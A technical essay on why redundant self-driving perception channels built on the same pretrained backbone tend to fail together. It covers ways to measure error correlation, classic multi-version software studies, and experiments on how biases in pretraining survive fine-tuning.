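# Reducing shared failures between redundant channels built on the same pretrained weights

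## Redundant channels and what a shared pretrained backbone does to them

Redundancy means giving a system more than one way to do a safety-critical job, so that a single failure does not cause an accident. In a sensor-driven machine such as a self-driving car, the unit of redundancy is the channel, a complete path from sensor input to safety-relevant output that can do the job without the others. Perception channels usually contain a neural network, and engineers almost always start from a pretrained model that someone else has published. If two channels start from the same model, they may fail on the same inputs, in which case the second adds much less protection than one would expect from its accuracy.

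Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors and brakes if either of them reports a pedestrian. The car misses the pedestrian only if both detectors do. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, examine several detectors running side by side in a driving simulator, and they use the term "affirmative" for this rule, which includes whatever any detector finds in the result. The rule also lets through the false alarms of both detectors, so the car brakes unnecessarily more often. Majority and unanimous rules strike a different balance between misses and false alarms. But no rule can recover an object that every detector missed, so the reliability of the whole system is limited by the joint failure probability, which is the probability that all channels are wrong on the same input.

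### Why independence makes redundancy pay

Suppose each of two detectors misses one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same pedestrians, both still miss one in 100, and the second detector provides no benefit. Each detector is equally accurate in both cases, so testing them one at a time doesn't reveal whether their misses overlap.

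When redundant channels fall short of one in 10,000, the usual reason is a common cause, a single fault or condition that makes several channels fail at once. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, notes in its vocabulary that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes a classic shared failure between redundant channels. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a number conversion in the software failed, and the specified response to any such error was to shut the processor down. That response is sensible for a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup takes over. But the backup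 was running the same code on the same flight, so both units stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the space agency's statement on the inquiry, attributes the loss to specification and design errors in that software.

Writing the software twice helps less than one might hope. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Every program passed more than 99% of the tests, and six passed all of them. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed.

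In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Across 48 programs, they counted 429 test cases on which two or more programs failed, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. A single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average. A majority vote among three still helped, failing on 131, but it would have failed on less than one if the programs had failed independently at the same rate. That gap is the practical reason why Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov advise developers of autonomous vehicles, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, not to assume independence and to base any estimate of failure correlation on experimental data where they can.

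### Backbones, heads and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large, general collection of images. The task the network learns in this round, called the pretraining objective, need not involve pedestrians. It may be predicting labels (supervised), predicting from the images alone (self-supervised), or matching images to captions (contrastive image-text). The saved set of weights that results is called a checkpoint.

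Nearly all of those weights are in the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, which are numbers that summarize the image. The head, a small part on top, turns the features into the task's output, here "pedestrian at this position" or "nothing there".

A team that wants a pedestrian detector can freeze a pretrained backbone and train only a head on its own images, which is called linear probing if the head is linear. It can also continue training all the weights, which is full fine-tuning. Or it can ignore the checkpoint and train from random weights using only its own data. Few teams choose the last option, mostly because of cost. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Picking on the Same Person* that large pretrained models are so expensive to make that they pay off only when the expense is spread over many uses. They counted 24 million downloads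 of one popular language model, BERT, in a single month of 2022.

Adding a channel takes especially little compute when the backbone is frozen. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 11 public pretrained backbones to outline organs and lesions in medical images. They ran each image through each backbone once, stored the features, and trained a one-layer head on them four times, each with a different random seed. Counting each trained head as a model gives four models per backbone.

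Choi and colleagues then scored every model on every test case by how well its outline overlapped the true one, and correlated the scores between models. Across five tasks, the average correlation was 0.867 to 0.955 for pairs of heads that shared a frozen checkpoint or sat on two sibling backbones trained from the same teacher model. For all other pairs it was 0.230 to 0.675. These scores are for outlines in medical images, not missed pedestrians, but the ordering is what we would expect, because a head receives only the backbone's features. If the backbone produces the same features for a person in dark clothes against a dark hedge as for the hedge alone, no head on top of it can tell the two apart, including a second head trained from another seed.

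At the upper end of the range for the other pairs, different backbones still did well and badly on many of the same cases.

### The shared-backbone inequality

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. It treats the backbone B as random, since pretraining on other images or from another seed would have produced a different one. For a fixed input, such as a particular pedestrian in a particular scene, let q_B be the probability that a channel built on B gets it wrong. Once B is given, the remaining randomness comes from fine-tuning, through the target images the team collected and the seed it used.

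If k channels share the backbone and the team fine-tunes them independently, all of them fail with probability q_B multiplied by itself k times. Averaging over the backbones that might have come out of pretraining gives E[q_B^k]. If each channel has its own independently trained backbone, the averaging happens separately for each channel, and the joint failure probability is (E[q_B])^k. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions, orders the two:

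$$\mathbb{E}[q_B^k] \;\ge\; \left(\mathbb{E}[q_B]\right)^k$$

For two channels, the two sides differ by exactly the variance of q_B. Sharing a backbone therefore doesn't raise the chance that both channels fail if every backbone would do equally well on the input, and raises it most if some backbones handle the input easily while others almost always fail on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a backbone is blind to the input with probability 0.1, and that a channel fails with probability 0.9 if its backbone is blind and 0.01 otherwise. A single channel then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. Two channels fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.081 if they share a backbone, compared with 0.099² ≈ 0.0098 if they use separate backbones.

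| Channels | All fail, shared backbone | All fail, separate backbones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.0098 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.00097 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.000096 |

A second channel cuts the failure probability tenfold if it has its own backbone, but by less than a fifth if it shares the first channel's. Adding more channels on the shared backbone helps little more. If one channel misses the pedestrian, a second on the same backbone also misses with probability 0.82, because the first miss is strong evidence that the backbone has a blind spot for this case. Cohen and colleagues conclude that rerunning the fine-tuning alone cannot in general repair a blind spot that comes from the backbone.

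The formula rests on several assumptions, and they do not all push the same way.

- The fine-tuning runs are independent once B is given. Two channels trained on the same target images break this. Cohen and colleagues handle that case by treating the backbone and the training sample together as the shared random thing, so the inequality survives with more packed into the shared part.
- All channels have the same q_B, which means the same fine-tuning recipe. With different recipes the joint failure probability is the average of the product of two different error rates, and it exceeds the independent figure only if those rates tend to rise and fall together from one backbone to the next. That seems likely for a real blind spot, though nothing guarantees it.
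- Separate backbones are independent draws. Public backbones often learn from overlapping collections of images, so the right-hand column of the table is probably flattering.
- The correct answer for each input is fixed. Noise in the labels would be a further source of dependence, which Cohen and colleagues leave out of their model.

Once a team has chosen a checkpoint, its backbone is either good or blind for any one input, and in the example the two channels fail together with probability 0.0001 or 0.81 respectively. The average over backbones becomes an observable failure rate over many inputs: if the checkpoint is blind to a tenth of the scenes the car meets, two channels built on it will fail together in about 8% of scenes.

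### Four ways to separate the channels, and what stays shared

All four design choices aim at decorrelation, a fall in joint failure towards what independent channels of the same accuracy would show.

- **Fine-tuning instead of freezing:** both channels start from the same checkpoint, but all their weights go on changing, in the hope that the two backbones move apart and lose some of their common blind spots.
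- **Different pretraining objectives:** each channel gets a backbone that learned a different task, for instance one from labels and one from captions, and so may have come to rely on different features.
- **One channel from scratch:** that channel inherits no weights from any pretrained model and so has no lineage, no ancestry of checkpoints and teacher models, in common with the other.
- **Different sensors:** one channel works from a camera and the other from, say, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), so that the raw inputs themselves differ.

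None of these removes every common cause, and the easiest one to overlook is the target data. Bommasani and colleagues expected models trained from scratch to share the fewest failures, linear probes on a common backbone the most, and fine-tuned models to fall in between. On photographs of faces, probing did produce more shared failures than fine-tuning, but the models trained from scratch shared the most. They suspect that these models all picked up quirks of the face dataset because they had seen no other data, while broad pretraining protected the others. That explanation is a conjecture, and the models they compared were doing two different tasks (spotting earrings and spotting necklaces), but the result counts against any simple rule that fewer shared weights mean fewer shared failures.

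Gaps in the target data do the same damage as quirks. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair and the project has 10,000 training examples of pedestrians. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows a wheelchair user, in which case every channel trained on that set has the same gap. Five times as much data brings the chance below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no way of training several models on the same sample can make up for information the sample lacks, and only more data helps.

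Labels are a shared cause of failure even when the two detectors are trained on different images. If the annotators never marked people half hidden behind parked cars, both detectors learn to treat such people as background. Labels act as a learned detector's specification, and Ron and colleagues traced many of the coincident failures among their 48 programs to places where the written specification was hard or ambiguous.

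The channels share a sensor under every choice except the last. Low sun in a shared camera blinds both networks, whatever their weights. Separate sensors do not fully solve this problem, because some faults arise between the sensor and the network. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists among them frozen frames, delayed data, and calibration errors that shift the sensors' measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears healthy.

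Channels may fail together simply because the scene is hard. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports that among 14 AI models that combine text, images and other inputs, the overlap between the sets of examples that any two models failed rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to between 0.42 and 0.49 under the strongest corruptions. Part of such a rise would occur even if the models failed independently, because models that fail more often share more failures by chance. Two independent models that each fail 30% of the time would overlap by 0.18, and two that each fail 60% of the time would overlap by 0.43.

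The theoretical argument is firmer, and it predates pretrained backbones. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee considered the fraction of all possible programs for a task that would fail on a given input. They proved that two programs drawn independently from that population fail independently only if this fraction is the same for practically every input. Otherwise, the probability that both fail exceeds the product of their individual failure probabilities by the variance of the fraction across inputs. The shared-backbone inequality has the same mathematical form, with the backbone in place of the input. Suppose half of all possible detectors fail on each of the hardest 2% of scenes, and one in a thousand fails on each of the rest. Two detectors built by separate teams, with no shared weights or data, would each fail on about 1.1% of scenes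 and would fail together on 0.5%, about forty times the rate that independence predicts.

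## How to measure whether two channels fail together

Some scenes are hard for every detector, so even channels that share no weights or data fail together more often than independence predicts. A count of shared failures is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Researchers have proposed several comparisons, and the same pair of channels can look diverse on one and nearly identical on another.

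Suppose a team runs two channels on 10,000 camera frames with known correct answers. Channel A gets 200 frames wrong, channel B gets 300 wrong, and 120 of these frames are ones that both channels get wrong.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,620 | 180 | 9,800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

If the errors were independent, B would be wrong on 3% of A's 200 bad frames, or 6 frames. All the measures below are calculated from the four counts in the middle of the table.

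| Measure | Question | Channels A and B | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure probability | How often are both channels wrong? | 120 / 10,000 = 1.2% | 0.06% |
| Homogenization ratio | How many times more often than chance are both wrong? | 1.2% / 0.06% = 20 | 1 |
| Conditional failure probability | If A is wrong, how likely is B to be wrong? | 120 / 200 = 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Error correlation (ρ) | How strongly do the two errors go together? | 0.0114 / 0.0239 = 0.48 | 0 |
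| Error inconsistency | How often is exactly one channel right? | (80 + 180) / 10,000 = 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | How far does agreement exceed chance, as a share of the most it could? | (0.974 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.47 | 0 |
| Cov | How often is at least one channel right? | 1 − 0.012 = 0.988 | 0.9994 |
| Cer | How often are both right? | 1 − 0.038 = 0.962 | 0.951 |

For a car that brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian, the joint failure probability matters most. But it is a poor measure of how different the channels are, because it also falls when either channel becomes more accurate. Bommasani and colleagues therefore divide it by the product of the individual failure rates to get the homogenization ratio. The ratio is 0 if the channels never fail together and above 1 if they fail together more often than expected by chance.

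Comparing the ratios of an accurate pair and an inaccurate pair is misleading, because a pair's ratio can't exceed one divided by the larger of its two error rates. The maximum is 33 for A and B, but a million for channels that each fail once in a million frames.

The conditional failure probability is easier to interpret. B also gets wrong 60% of the frames that A gets wrong, so it catches 40% of A's failures. The probability depends on the direction, since A gets wrong only 40% of the frames that B gets wrong.

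*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) introduced error inconsistency to study when combining two image classifiers improves accuracy. It is the fraction of examples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. On these examples the combination may be right or wrong, so a second model can help. A higher value means more diversity.

Cohen's kappa began as a measure of agreement between human raters, and *Beyond accuracy* (2020) adapted it to the errors of humans and neural networks. A and B agree on 97.4% of frames, meaning both are right or both are wrong, but chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement. Chance agreement is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates (*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, 2021). Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible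 excess. It equals ρ if the channels have the same error rate, and is otherwise somewhat closer to zero.

Nagao and Machida use Cov (coverage of errors) and Cer (certainty of accurate prediction) as the upper and lower bounds on how often the system is right, whatever rule combines the channels. A high Cer can result from shared failures. A and B are right at the same time more often than independent channels of the same accuracy would be, because their errors fall on the same frames and leave more frames with no errors.

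### From correlation to joint failure

The error correlation links the accuracy of the single channels to the failure rate of the pair. Let $F_1$ be 1 if channel 1 is wrong on a frame and 0 if it is right, and define $F_2$ in the same way. Their averages are the error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the average of the product $F_1F_2$ is the joint failure probability. The covariance of the two is the joint failure probability minus $p_1p_2$. Dividing this by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$, gives ρ. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, turn the definition around:

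$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} + p_1p_2$$

For A and B the first term is 0.0114 and the second is 0.0006, so nearly all of their joint failures come from the correlation. If both channels have the same small error rate p, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{both wrong}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

If a single channel fails with probability p, adding the second channel cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 1/(ρ + p). Lowering p increases this factor until p is well below ρ, after which the factor stays at about 1/ρ.

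| Each channel is wrong on | Gain at ρ = 0 | Gain at ρ = 0.01 | Gain at ρ = 0.1 | Gain at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame in 100 | 100 | 50 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 frame in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 frame in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 |

For two accurate channels with equal error rates, the correlation ρ between their failures is almost equal to the probability that the second channel fails when the first does. A correlation of 0.01 would be negligible in most of statistics, but here it means that the second channel misses about one in a hundred of the first channel's failures, so adding it can make the system at most about 100 times safer.

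Gottschalk and colleagues care about this because of testing. They estimate that showing a car's perception to be safer than a human driver takes at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames if one tests the whole system directly. With two independent channels, testing each separately would bring this down to about 52 million. With ρ = 0.01 the figure is about 37 billion, and the correlations they measured between real networks were at least ten times higher than that. (Proving that ρ is low enough to help takes about as many frames as the direct test.)

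A third channel helps less than the second. If ρ is 0.01 between the first two channels, and also 0.01 between "both of these fail" and "the third fails", the total gain is about 1,000, of which the third channel contributes a factor of ten. The same ρ means a larger overlap this time, with the third channel failing in about a tenth of the cases where the first two have both failed.

### Why a weaker channel can look decorrelated

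ρ reaches 1 only if the two channels fail on exactly the same frames, which is impossible if one of them fails more often than the other. The most they can share is every failure of the better channel. If $p_1$ is the smaller error rate, this gives a ceiling of

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

The maximum possible ρ for A and B is 0.81, so their 0.48 is closer to complete overlap than it looks. The minimum is just below zero when failures are rare. If A and B shared no failures, ρ would be −0.025.

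Suppose we replace B with a much worse channel that gets 2,000 frames wrong, including all 200 that A gets wrong. The new channel never catches a failure of A's, and the joint failure probability rises from 1.2% to 2%. Yet ρ falls from 0.48 to 0.29, κ falls from 0.47 to 0.15, the homogenization ratio falls from 20 to 5, and error inconsistency rises from 2.6% to 18%. All four measures make the useless channel look more diverse than B. Only the joint and the conditional failure probability show that the pair got worse.

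Something close to this happened among the 27 programs that Knight and Leveson tested on a million cases. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. The Irvine program failed on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed, so running it alongside the Virginia program would not have prevented any of those failures. Yet the correlation between the two programs' failures is only 0.59, the highest value possible with those error rates.

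Kappa has the same weakness. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low error consistency that earlier work found between humans and neural networks to the large difference in their accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues avoid the problem by mostly comparing models with 74 to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A team that can't match its channels' accuracy this closely can divide ρ by its ceiling, or report the conditional failure probability in both directions alongside ρ.

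### Frames, objects and encounters

So far we have counted each frame as either right or wrong, and a detector that finds eleven of the twelve people and vehicles in a street scene still gets the frame wrong. Nagao and Machida give an example with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Cov and Cer are both zero if we count frames, but if we count objects, at least one detector is right about two of the three and both are right about one.

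Their object-level versions, Cov_OD and Cer_OD, do this for every frame and then average. For a frame x, let O(x) be the set of all real objects plus all false alarms, and let $E_i(x)$ be the ones that detector i gets wrong, whether by missing a real object or by reporting one that isn't there. With |S| frames in the test set,

$$\text{Cov\_OD} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_x \frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}, \qquad \text{Cer\_OD} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_x \frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

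How much a second channel appears to help can depend on whether you measure by frame or by object. In the driving simulator, Nagao and Machida ran the detector YOLOv8n alone, then added a second, RT-DETR. Cov, which is measured by frame, rose only from 0.689 to 0.710, so the share of frames that no detector got fully right fell by about 7%. Cov_OD, which is measured by object, rose from 0.806 to 0.904, so the share of errors common to all detectors halved.

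Cov_OD is limited as a safety measure because it treats a false alarm from one detector as covered when the other correctly reports nothing. A car that brakes if either detector reports an object will still brake for that false alarm, so Cov_OD is an upper bound that the system doesn't reach. Cov_OD also weights every frame equally, so a pedestrian whom both detectors miss counts for less in a crowded frame than in an empty one. A team worried about missed pedestrians would do better to count only the pedestrians both detectors miss.

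In video, even counting each object separately in every frame is too fine, because consecutive frames often show the same object. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames taken less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated, and that little of this correlation remains after ten metres. At 24 frames per second, a single pedestrian whom both channels miss for five seconds would account for all 120 joint failures in the table. The measured ρ is much less reliable if those 120 failures are really one, so it seems safer to count each encounter with a person or vehicle once.

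### Different weights and different features

One can also compare two networks' internals instead of their errors. The crudest way is to measure the distance between their weights. This can mislead badly, because reordering the units in a layer along with their connections can change the weights a lot without changing the function the network computes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods for generating several models produced solutions with different weights but similar predictions. The distance that fine-tuning moves a backbone's weights therefore doesn't measure decorrelation.

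Comparing features avoids the reordering problem. The best-known method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how similar each network's features are for every pair of test images, then scores how well the two networks' patterns of similarity match, from 0 to 1. But the score summarizes all the features on all the images, while safety depends on a few features on a few images. Two backbones could score close to 1 yet differ in the feature that separates a dark coat from a dark hedge. They could also score low because they represent most images differently, yet both lack that feature.

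Comparing only what matters for the task works better. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares the internal quantities on which two systems base their choices. For pairs of networks, this measure correlated strongly with κ.

Similar errors are also limited evidence that two networks work the same way internally. *Beyond accuracy* points out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies, so two networks can fail on the same images for different reasons. In a redundant system, those reasons matter less than the shared failure itself. Knight and Leveson likewise say of their programs that, operationally, it only matters that they fail on the same input.

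### What an average hides

Every measure in the table is an average over the test set, and different situations can produce the same average. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 frames show people in poor light. On these frames A fails 40% of the time and B fails 60% of the time, independently, and neither ever fails on the other 9,500. A is then wrong on 200 frames, B on 300 and both on 0.4 × 0.6 × 500 = 120, as in the table. The whole correlation of 0.48 comes from mixing hard frames with easy ones, because the channels fail independently within each group.

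Alternatively, both channels may fail on all 120 frames that show, for example, people lying on the road, and never fail together on any other frame. The counts are again identical, but B catches none of A's failures on people lying on the road and all of A's other failures. A team needs a breakdown by type of scene to know which case it has.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether difficulty explained the correlations they measured. They trained pairs of small networks from random weights on handwritten letters and on small photographs of animals and vehicles, varying whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and the method of setting the initial weights. They used the networks' confidence as a stand-in for difficulty, measuring it by the entropy of the probabilities each network assigned to the possible answers. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability goes to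 one answer. They added the two networks' entropies for each image, sorted the images by the total, and split them into eight equal groups.

Over all images, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.74. If difficulty explained all of this correlation and confidence captured difficulty, the correlation within each confidence group should have been about zero. It was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident group. In the most confident group it was 0.99 or 1.0 for every combination, even for networks with different training data and architectures.

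This is a problem for any safety mechanism that relies on doubt or disagreement. Such a monitor can flag an image when one network is unsure or the two give different answers, but it cannot detect the error when both confidently give the same wrong answer.

The figure of 1.0 needs care because Gottschalk and colleagues do not report how many errors each group contained, and the most confident groups probably contained very few. Sorting by joint confidence also favours images on which the networks agree, and two networks that agree are either both right or both wrong. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels, in which case both networks were right. The result shows that when one network was confidently wrong in these groups, the other almost never corrected the error, but it doesn't show that confident shared errors are common.

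### Why separate development does not give independence

The example with 500 badly lit frames is a small version of the theory that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. If θ(x) is the share of all possible programs that fail on input x, two independently developed versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

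Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the variance term by noting that when one version fails, this is evidence that the input is difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too, even though the teams never communicated.

How far the rate of joint failure exceeds the rate under independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, and average difficulty is a bad guide to that variation. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally likely condition. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, and both land tails with probability 0.26, hardly more than the 0.25 that independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues construct the opposite case, with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program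 fails only 0.58% of the time, but nearly all of the failures occur on two rare inputs. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate under independence, so adding the second program removes little more than a third of the failures.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture dependence that varies so much from input to input, so they used the whole distribution of θ, the proportion of programs that fail on a given input. In one hypothetical case, 99% of inputs cause no failures, up to a tenth of programs fail on each of the rest, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions then improves reliability about a hundredfold, while independence predicts an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

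When two channels share a backbone, a measured ρ of 0.48 includes the effects of both the backbone and hard scenes, and the four counts can't separate them. One way to separate them is to build a second pair with separate backbones and the same accuracies, test it on the same frames, and see how much of the correlation remains.

The theory also suggests a way out. Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption and let the teams work by deliberately different methods, an approach known as forced diversity. Each method then has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, and the variance turns into a covariance:

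$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of all frames are dark and the other half have glare from a low sun. Channel A fails on 4% of the dark frames and 0.1% of the frames with glare, or about 2% overall. If channel B has the same weakness, the two fail together on 0.08% of frames. If B has the opposite weakness, they fail together on 0.004%. Independent channels with the same overall failure rates would fail together on 0.042% of frames, about ten times as often as the second pair.

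Littlewood and Miller show that this is possible in principle, but not that a given project can achieve it. Their model doesn't identify which differences in method lead to opposite weaknesses in practice. They do find that two versions based on different decisions are likely to behave differently. For certain systems that work as long as one version works, they derive the best way to distribute the differences among the versions. They find no comparably simple rule for a majority vote among three.

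In the Knight and Leveson experiment, two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million test cases. Their reported test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. Three programs failed together on 343 cases, and four on 242. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher or local habit can't be the whole explanation.

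The difficulty argument would predict some of the mistakes. A program can decide whether three radar points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that would account for the shared faults. One explanation they offer is that compilers and tests catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer but miss common misconceptions. If so, testing improves the individual programs but makes their remaining failures more alike.

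Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating its methods and results. In the original paper, they limited the result to the one application, a small program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile, and said explicitly that the technique may still be worth using.

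Littlewood and colleagues think that readers, especially in the United States, have overemphasized the negative half of the result. In the same data, systems of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. However, they warn that this is only an average, and that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

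## Freezing or fine-tuning a backbone that both channels share

The cheapest way to get two different channels is to download one checkpoint and adapt it twice, which avoids a second round of pretraining. The team can vary how many of the backbone's weights may change and which random choices differ between the two training runs. The channels have the least room to differ when both backbones are frozen and the most when both are fully fine-tuned.

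### Why a blind spot survives fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the problem with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights w in small steps. For a target example with input x and correct answer y (0 or 1), the gradient that sets the step is

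$$\nabla \ell_{w}(x, y) = \left(\sigma(w^\top x) - y\right) x$$

The bracket is a single number, the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. Each step therefore adds some multiple of x to the weights, and the total change after any number of steps is a weighted sum of the target inputs. The span of the data is the set of all such sums. If a direction in input space is at right angles to every target example, the weights never move in that direction, and the fine-tuned classifier responds to it exactly as the pretrained one did. Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than numbers in each input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, and many projects have fewer labelled images than that.

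A toy pedestrian classifier has three inputs, for a body outline, moving legs and reflective tape. Pretraining gave them weights of 1, 1 and −4. The last is negative because the tape in the pretraining images was mostly on traffic barriers. If no fine-tuning image shows tape, the third input is always zero during fine-tuning, so its weight stays at −4. A second channel fine-tuned from the same checkpoint also keeps the −4 if none of its images shows tape, even if it uses a different seed or image order, or images collected by another team. The first two weights may differ considerably between the channels, but both will still miss a road worker wearing reflective tape.

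Real networks are nonlinear, and a change made for one kind of image can alter their response to another, so the argument is a guide to what to expect, not a proof.

### Yellow squares, tennis balls and fences

To test it, Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so that the square became a clue to "dog". They pretrained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on these pictures and adapted it to several smaller datasets without yellow squares. Then they pasted the square onto test images that the adapted network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

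With a frozen backbone, the square caused extra errors on all the target datasets. It still caused extra errors after full fine-tuning, though less often. Marking even a small share of the dog pictures was enough, and marking more did not consistently strengthen the effect. A team therefore can't assume that a misleading pattern is harmless because it was rare in the pretraining data.

In the next experiment, the square was added to target training images at random, so it no longer predicted any class. Full fine-tuning removed the network's sensitivity to the square, but training a new head on the frozen backbone did not remove it completely. This fits the linear argument, since some target images now contained the square, but only full fine-tuning could change the features that responded to it.

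The fine-tuning result may be weaker than it looks. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with other architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The square still fooled the frozen networks, but under full fine-tuning, every other architecture resisted it better than ResNet-18 did.

This can happen without a planted cue. An ordinary ImageNet model tends to predict "tennis ball" when an image contains a yellow circle and "chainlink fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has neither class, yet overlaying these patterns on CIFAR-10 test images shifted the predictions of models adapted from ImageNet heavily towards particular classes, with both frozen and fine-tuned backbones. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 showed no such shift.

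In another test, they pretrained a network on pictures in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people. They then adapted it to 485 pictures of each animal with no people in them. Adding people to the pictures still affected the network's answers.

These experiments measured one adapted network at a time, so they show that a copy inherits the cue but not how often two copies would fail on the same image. Two channels that both respond to a fence pattern could still differ in how strong the pattern must be to change their answers.

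### Overwriting what the backbone brought along

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained a network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, then fine-tuned all its weights to recognize 11 other attributes, with 1,024 images for each. For seven attributes, the fine-tuned network was no more gender-biased than networks that started with less bias. It was more biased for the other four, but more data helped. The difference disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

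Changing the mix of images also helped. In one version of the eye-bag task, women made up 20% of the positive examples, and the most accurate network's false alarm rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30%, with the total still at 1,024 images, cut the gap to 27 points without reducing accuracy. At 40%, the gap was 5 points, with a small loss of accuracy. Giving more weight to the existing images of women achieved part of the same improvement.

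Changing the fine-tuning data similarly helped with gaps in the pretraining data. Networks had to recognize household objects from around the world after fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection. A network pretrained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on more diverse pictures. Doubling the diverse share to 20%, or about 13 more of these images, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%.

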